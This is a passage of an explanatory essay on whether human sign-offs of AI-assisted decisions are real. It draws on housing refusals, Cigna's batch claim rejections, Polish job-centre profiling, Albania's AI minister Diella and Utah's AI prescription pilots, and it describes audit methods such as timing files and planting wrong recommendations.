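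In a Dutch experiment, 2,483 people judged public organisations instead of individuals. They held the organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff, but more responsible when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when it came from outside. A city could therefore be held less responsible if it bought its AI adviser instead of building it, even though the supplier doesn't answer to tenants.

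These results may differ because of the country, the kind of mistake or the person blamed, and no single experiment compared all of these. The American judge also erred by being lenient. Housing offices are more likely to face complaints about wrongful refusals, and Ozer and colleagues couldn't test the equivalent mistake, jailing someone unnecessarily. The officer therefore can't rely on the AI to protect her from blame, and she has no good evidence that the public would punish her more for overruling it, though her manager might.

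Explaining the software better is unlikely to change whom people blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that making an AI system explainable did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. The mother still needs an explanation for her appeal.

*Reduced perceived discretion, diminished felt accountability, and ineffective gender representation* (2026) reports an experiment with 399 respondents on officials who deal directly with the public, in which AI assistance made them feel less accountable. An officer could then be blamed for a refusal that she didn't feel accountable for when she signed it. Writing down her reason before she sends the refusal letter might help, though the experiment didn't test this.

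A city with limited staff should give priority to answering for its decisions to refuse families a flat. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* reports three survey experiments with 1,135 people in China. Accountability mattered most to participants' views of legitimacy when an AI decision left them worse off. When the decision benefited them, they cared more about how effective the system was.

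### Albania's AI minister

Albania has tried the reverse arrangement, in which the AI holds the title and a human answers for it. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a government chatbot, as a minister who would oversee public contracts and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Tirana Times (2025) reports that the presidential decree appointing Rama also made him directly responsible for Diella. When a woman named Bisha sued over the use of her image and voice for the avatar, the defendants were Rama, the Council of Ministers, the state agency that developed it and a private company, according to DW.

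Prosecutors have since accused senior officials at that agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) notes that this is an awkward anniversary for a minister meant to end corruption. The accusations concern people, but software that can't take a bribe still depends on the people who build and run it.

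Diella apparently still had the title of minister in mid-November 2026, when 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* described a video message in which it presented a new model for centralised purchasing. Its role in awarding contracts was still mostly a promise. Rama has said that it will "eventually" help to evaluate tenders. In the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), from about October, the economy minister promises AI in procurement within the autumn. An undated notice from the Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives the autumn of the following year.

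So far, Diella seems mainly to have announced what humans decided. The decree at least makes Rama responsible, and he can change what Diella does or switch it off, which the housing officer can't do with her AI adviser.

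## Checking whether a sign-off is real

In her letter, the housing officer tells the mother that she read what the mother wrote and made the decision herself. An officer who had read nothing could have written the same letter. An auditor, court or manager can look at how long the file was open, how often the officer disagrees with the AI adviser, what reasons she gives, and what happens on appeal. Any of these can make an officer look more or less careful than she was.

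### Time per case

A notorious example of fast signing comes from American health insurance, where many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, the insurer Cigna used a computer program, much simpler than AI, to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for that diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Internal documents showed that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds per case on more than 300,000 rejections over two months in 2022.

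At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. At six minutes each, they would have taken her about six years of full-time work. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through five words in 1.2 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system existed to speed up payment, and did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. The Associated Press (2023) reported that a class action filed in California made similar allegations.

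An auditor needs the time spent on each file because an average doesn't show how the time was divided. If a doctor spent two minutes on one claim in a hundred and no time on the other 99, the average would also be 1.2 seconds. Former Cigna doctors described the process, and one said, "We literally click and submit," adding that it took ten seconds to do fifty.

If the officer had a file open for less time than it takes to read, she almost certainly didn't read it then, though she may have read it earlier or on paper. Not reading it isn't a fault if the file didn't need to be read, like the application from another city. A long time is weaker evidence that she did read it, because she may have left the file open while doing something else.

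Comparing the time spent on different files is more informative. An officer who reads the files will spend longer on twelve pages with a letter than on two pages without one. If she spends about six minutes on each, she is probably working to the quota. The quota is also evidence against her managers. An article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Company doctors complained that nobody could do the job well in that time.

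### How often the official agrees

An official can review an AI adviser's recommendations carefully and still agree so often that they look like a rubber stamp. The better of the two reviewers in the earlier example overturned 40 of 100 wrong recommendations and 18 of 900 right ones, and so agreed with the AI in 94.2% of cases. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones overturned | Right ones overturned | Agreement with the AI | Right decisions |
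|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 18 | 94.2% | 922 |
| Overturns 58 files at random | about 6 | about 52 | 94.2% | about 854 |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 900 |
| Never makes a mistake | 100 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 |

When an AI is right nine times in ten, a reviewer who never makes a mistake agrees with it nine times in ten. A reviewer who overturns one file in ten at random has the same agreement rate, so if a manager set a target of 10% disagreement, officers could meet it that way.

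An office can't have corrected more errors than the number of recommendations it changed, so the agreement rate limits how many errors it can have corrected. If officers changed 5 recommendations in 1,000 and an audit finds that the system gets about 30 in 1,000 wrong, they corrected at most 5 of those 30. But the auditor has to establish the error rate independently, which is expensive.

Counsellors in Polish job centres rarely overruled their profiling software. From 2014 to 2019, they interviewed unemployed people and entered the answers into the software, which scored each person and assigned them one of three profiles. About a third of people were given the profile that excluded them from most programmes. Counsellors could change the profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship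 through information technology*. If the software had given 5% of people the wrong profile, the counsellors' changes could have corrected at most about one mistake in nine.

Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, but this does not by itself show that they were rubber stamps, because 49.3% of them had changed a profile at least once. The two figures are compatible because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 people in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two.

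Counsellors could also influence the result before the software calculated it. They asked people what made it hard to find work, but the list of answers did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked the nearest option, such as "too much competition". Others made sure homeless people were put in the lowest profile whatever their score. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that some counsellors adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person, while many treated the computer's result as final.

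We therefore can't tell from the 0.58% whether counsellors accepted whatever the software produced or had already decided the answer themselves. Interview times suggest that many had little time to do more than fill in the form. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less, which leaves at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions the software couldn't answer from existing records.

### What it costs to disagree

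A Polish counsellor who wanted to change a profile had to type a justification and was shown a green warning that the system registered every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska count this among the reasons counsellors so rarely made changes. Similarly, staff using the British immigration tool IPIC had to explain rejecting its recommendations but not accepting them.

An auditor can time how much longer it takes to refuse the AI's advice than to accept it. If refusing takes a housing officer an extra twelve minutes, each refusal uses up time that could have gone to two other families. The auditor should also check whether managers query overrides more often than agreements, and whether officers disagree with the AI less often when the queue is long.

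If overriding the software is hard, officers are under pressure to agree with it, but that doesn't show that any particular officer gave in. Half of the Polish counsellors overrode the software at least once despite the warning. To find out how much the pressure matters, the city could drop the extra paperwork for a random half of its officers for a month. If they start to disagree much more often, the paperwork was probably suppressing disagreement. The auditor would still have to check whether the additional overrides were right.

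### Copied reasons

An auditor can easily compare the reasons in a signed letter with the AI's draft. In simple cases, matching text is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because the correct reason for refusing a non-resident, for example, is always the same. Since a chatbot can rephrase a paragraph in a second, different wording is also weak evidence that the signer considered the case.

Reasons can also be specific to the person without making sense. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, a requirement that no first test could meet.

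Copied mistakes are much better evidence that an officer didn't check the file properly. If page 1 of the file lists five family members but the AI's draft and the signed letter both list four, the officer can't have checked that fact properly. A correct detail that the AI left out is evidence that the officer did look at the file. An officer who mentions the mould on page 9 when the AI's summary didn't has almost certainly seen that page.

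The auditor could also give the officer a few of last week's files, without the AI's recommendations, and ask her to explain the refusals. She won't remember most of them, but if she had a reason for refusing, she should usually be able to find it again in the file.

### The files nobody opens

So far we have assumed that an official sees every file, but in hiring, software often sorts applicants before any human sees them. In *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, the regulator ICO drew on evidence from more than 30 employers and concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely" relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, some may have wrongly classed their tools as only supporting human decisions. The conflict between saving time and involving a person was most noticeable when employers rejected candidates.

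These findings are less firm than an audit's would be. The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not study what happened to candidates, so the number of people who lost a job this way is unknown. The law firm Browne Jacobson suggests employers may have wrongly assumed that it is enough for a recruiter to review a shortlist at some point.

A shortlist can make the agreement rate meaningless. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Suppose its software passes 300 applicants to recruiters, who turn down 200 of them. The recruiters disagree with the software two times in three, so they appear to be using their own judgment. But the software rejected the other 9,700 applicants by itself. Spending two minutes on each would take a recruiter 323 hours.

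An organisation's own account of its checking is also poor evidence. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of AI adopters said they checked the AI's outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The survey covered many uses of AI that involve no decision about a person, so it doesn't contradict the hiring findings. But an employer whose recruiters carefully read a shortlist could honestly report significant checking, even if nobody looked at the applicants the AI rejected. The housing auditor should therefore start from the list of everyone who applied, including any families the system filtered out before an officer saw them.

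### Results on appeal

If families win many of their appeals, something is probably wrong with the refusals, but a small number of appeals is much weaker evidence that the refusals are sound. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a rejection of the kind its doctors signed in batches. At that rate, 300,000 rejections would lead to 15,000 appeals and leave 285,000 decisions without a second look.

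Appeals also miss every mistake in the applicant's favour, since a family that wrongly gets priority won't complain. And it matters who hears the appeal. Van Terheyden lost his appeal inside Cigna but won before an independent reviewer, seven months after the blood test, and the company paid. An office that sends appeals to another officer who has the same six minutes and sees the same AI recommendation will probably uphold most of its refusals, whether or not they are right.

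The auditor should look at why families won their appeals. If the mother wins because of new photographs, her success is not evidence against the first officer. But if she wins because of the letter that was already on page 9, the officer either missed it or misjudged it. The auditor should also reopen a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

### Planting wrong recommendations

The most direct way to find out whether officers catch errors is to plant some in their work. The auditor takes 50 closed files on which experienced officers, given plenty of time, have agreed on the right answer. She changes the names and dates, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and adds them to the ordinary queue. The officers know that the city runs such tests but not which files are involved. Some airport X-ray machines similarly insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags.

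No letter from a planted file may go out, and no planted approval may take a real flat off the list. The software should block both after the officer approves the file, at a step she can't see. Somebody should also check every planted file at the end of each day.

Suppose the officer overturns 20 of the 50 planted files. Her catch rate in the test is 40%, but with a sample this small, a standard 95% confidence interval puts her underlying rate between about 28% and 54%. For an officer who overturns only one, the range is about 0.4% to 10%. The ranges don't overlap, so the test can distinguish the two officers even if both agree with the AI in more than 90% of their ordinary files. Ten planted files would be too few, since catching four of them gives a range of 17% to 69%.

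Planting errors also takes much less time than finding the system's own errors. If the system gets 3 files in 100 wrong, the auditor would need about 1,670 ordinary files to find 50 errors. At 24 minutes each, working out the right answers would take her almost 670 hours.

The test should also measure how often the officer overturns correct recommendations, which takes a bigger sample. If she overturns one of 50, the range is again 0.4% to 10%, too wide to show whether she helps or harms. The careful reviewer who overturned 18 of 900 has a range of 1.3% to 3.1%, which is below the 4.4% limit worked out earlier for a reviewer like her, so she passes.

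The auditor should plant errors that resemble the system's real ones, such as an overlooked letter or an outdated tenancy record, because anyone will catch an absurd recommendation. Officers may also read more carefully if they know a test is under way, so a few planted files a week, all year round, would give a better picture of their normal work than 50 in a fortnight.

The mother's complaint is about one letter, and an officer's catch rate, whether 2% or 40% of errors, doesn't show how closely she read that letter before signing it. A court would need evidence about the file, such as whether the officer opened page 9, for how long, and what she wrote before sending the letter. The city chooses what its software records, so if it kept none of this, a court would have some reason to hold the missing evidence against the city and not the family.

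### Relaxing the checks in stages

An office can also begin by checking everything and reduce the checks only as evidence comes in. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026 the state approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages of physician review. Physicians approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI system issues prescriptions by itself and physicians review them daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe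 acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

Only the first stage involves a sign-off. After that, the AI decides and the physicians measure how well it does. This is open automation with quality control, since nobody tells the later patients that a doctor chose their cream.

If physicians find no bad prescriptions among 100 in the first stage, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they find none among 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every bad prescription. If they catch only 40%, finding two would suggest that there were about five. A staged review therefore also needs planted errors, to measure how many the physicians catch.

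Nolla Health reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations in real cases. As with other agreement rates, the meaning of this figure depends on whether the clinicians saw the recommendation before they decided.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has a good check on sign-offs in its general rules for AI pilot programs, the *Regulatory Relief Process*. It expects companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with one another. Suppose two doctors who assess the same patients separately choose different treatments 12% of the time, but reviewers disagree with the AI only 4% of the time. Either the AI is unusually close to what most doctors would choose, or the reviewers are going along with it. The company could find out which by having some reviewers choose a treatment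 before they see the AI's.

Under the rules, companies are also expected to publish the results that triggered each new stage. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. After about three months, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board has challenged the pilot and that the AI office declined to suspend it.

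A city could phase in automated housing decisions in the same way, if the law allows them. But it should relax its checks more slowly than Utah, because a patient whose cream causes a rash will probably notice and complain, while a family wrongly refused a flat may never find out about the error.

### Whether officials can do the job at all

All these checks are worth running only if officials can catch errors when they try. Ben Green, whose experiments with Chen compared people's predictions with an algorithm's, doubts that they reliably can. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise the official's discretion to overrule the algorithm, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He found that none of the seven offered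 a standard for telling whether a particular arrangement was meaningful. (The ICO's draft criteria came later.)

Most of the evidence Green reviewed suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, but typically made the results worse. Green concludes that a human check gives governments false confidence in flawed systems and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to junior staff.

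Green wants to move the burden from the official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the system suits the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. He does not propose banning algorithms or letting them decide alone.

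The scoring rules behind Poland's profiles of the unemployed appeared in no law, and the ministry refused to disclose them until a court ruled against it in 2016. Counsellors could not have fixed this by working more carefully, because they couldn't give the unemployed a say in those rules. According to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), the government withdrew the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that it violated data protection standards.

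One reply to Green is that some officials do catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. Some of the bail judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss also improved on the algorithm. This is a reason to test whether officials catch errors in each office, and Green's proposal would require much the same.

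Another reply, in the spirit of Huq, is that an office with a good algorithm and an imperfect reviewer may still do better than it did before. Green and Chen's own participants predicted better with advice than without it. An agency that waits for proof that its reviewers work could keep making worse decisions in the meantime. Green's proposal partly meets this point, because it lets the agency use evidence that the algorithm helps. But the agency would also have to show that the review works, and a city could reasonably ask why it should give up a better system because its reviewers add nothing. It could stop pretending to review decisions and automate openly, where the law allows.

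Accuracy is also not the only reason to involve a person, since the mother may be owed a reader even if that reader catches few mistakes. But this justifies involving an officer only if the officer reads the letter rather than just signing it.

An agency can get some evidence about human oversight before it starts using the system. The city, for example, could run the AI adviser on closed files for a month, plant 50 errors, and measure how many its officers catch with six minutes per file and then with twelve.

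Public approval is harder to secure than evidence because councillors can rubber-stamp too. If they get a 200-page justification on the evening of the vote, they are in the same position as the housing officer with her sixty files. They would have a better chance of really deciding if the first page gave the share of planted errors that officers caught, the time officers had for each file, and the catch rate below which the city would switch the system off.
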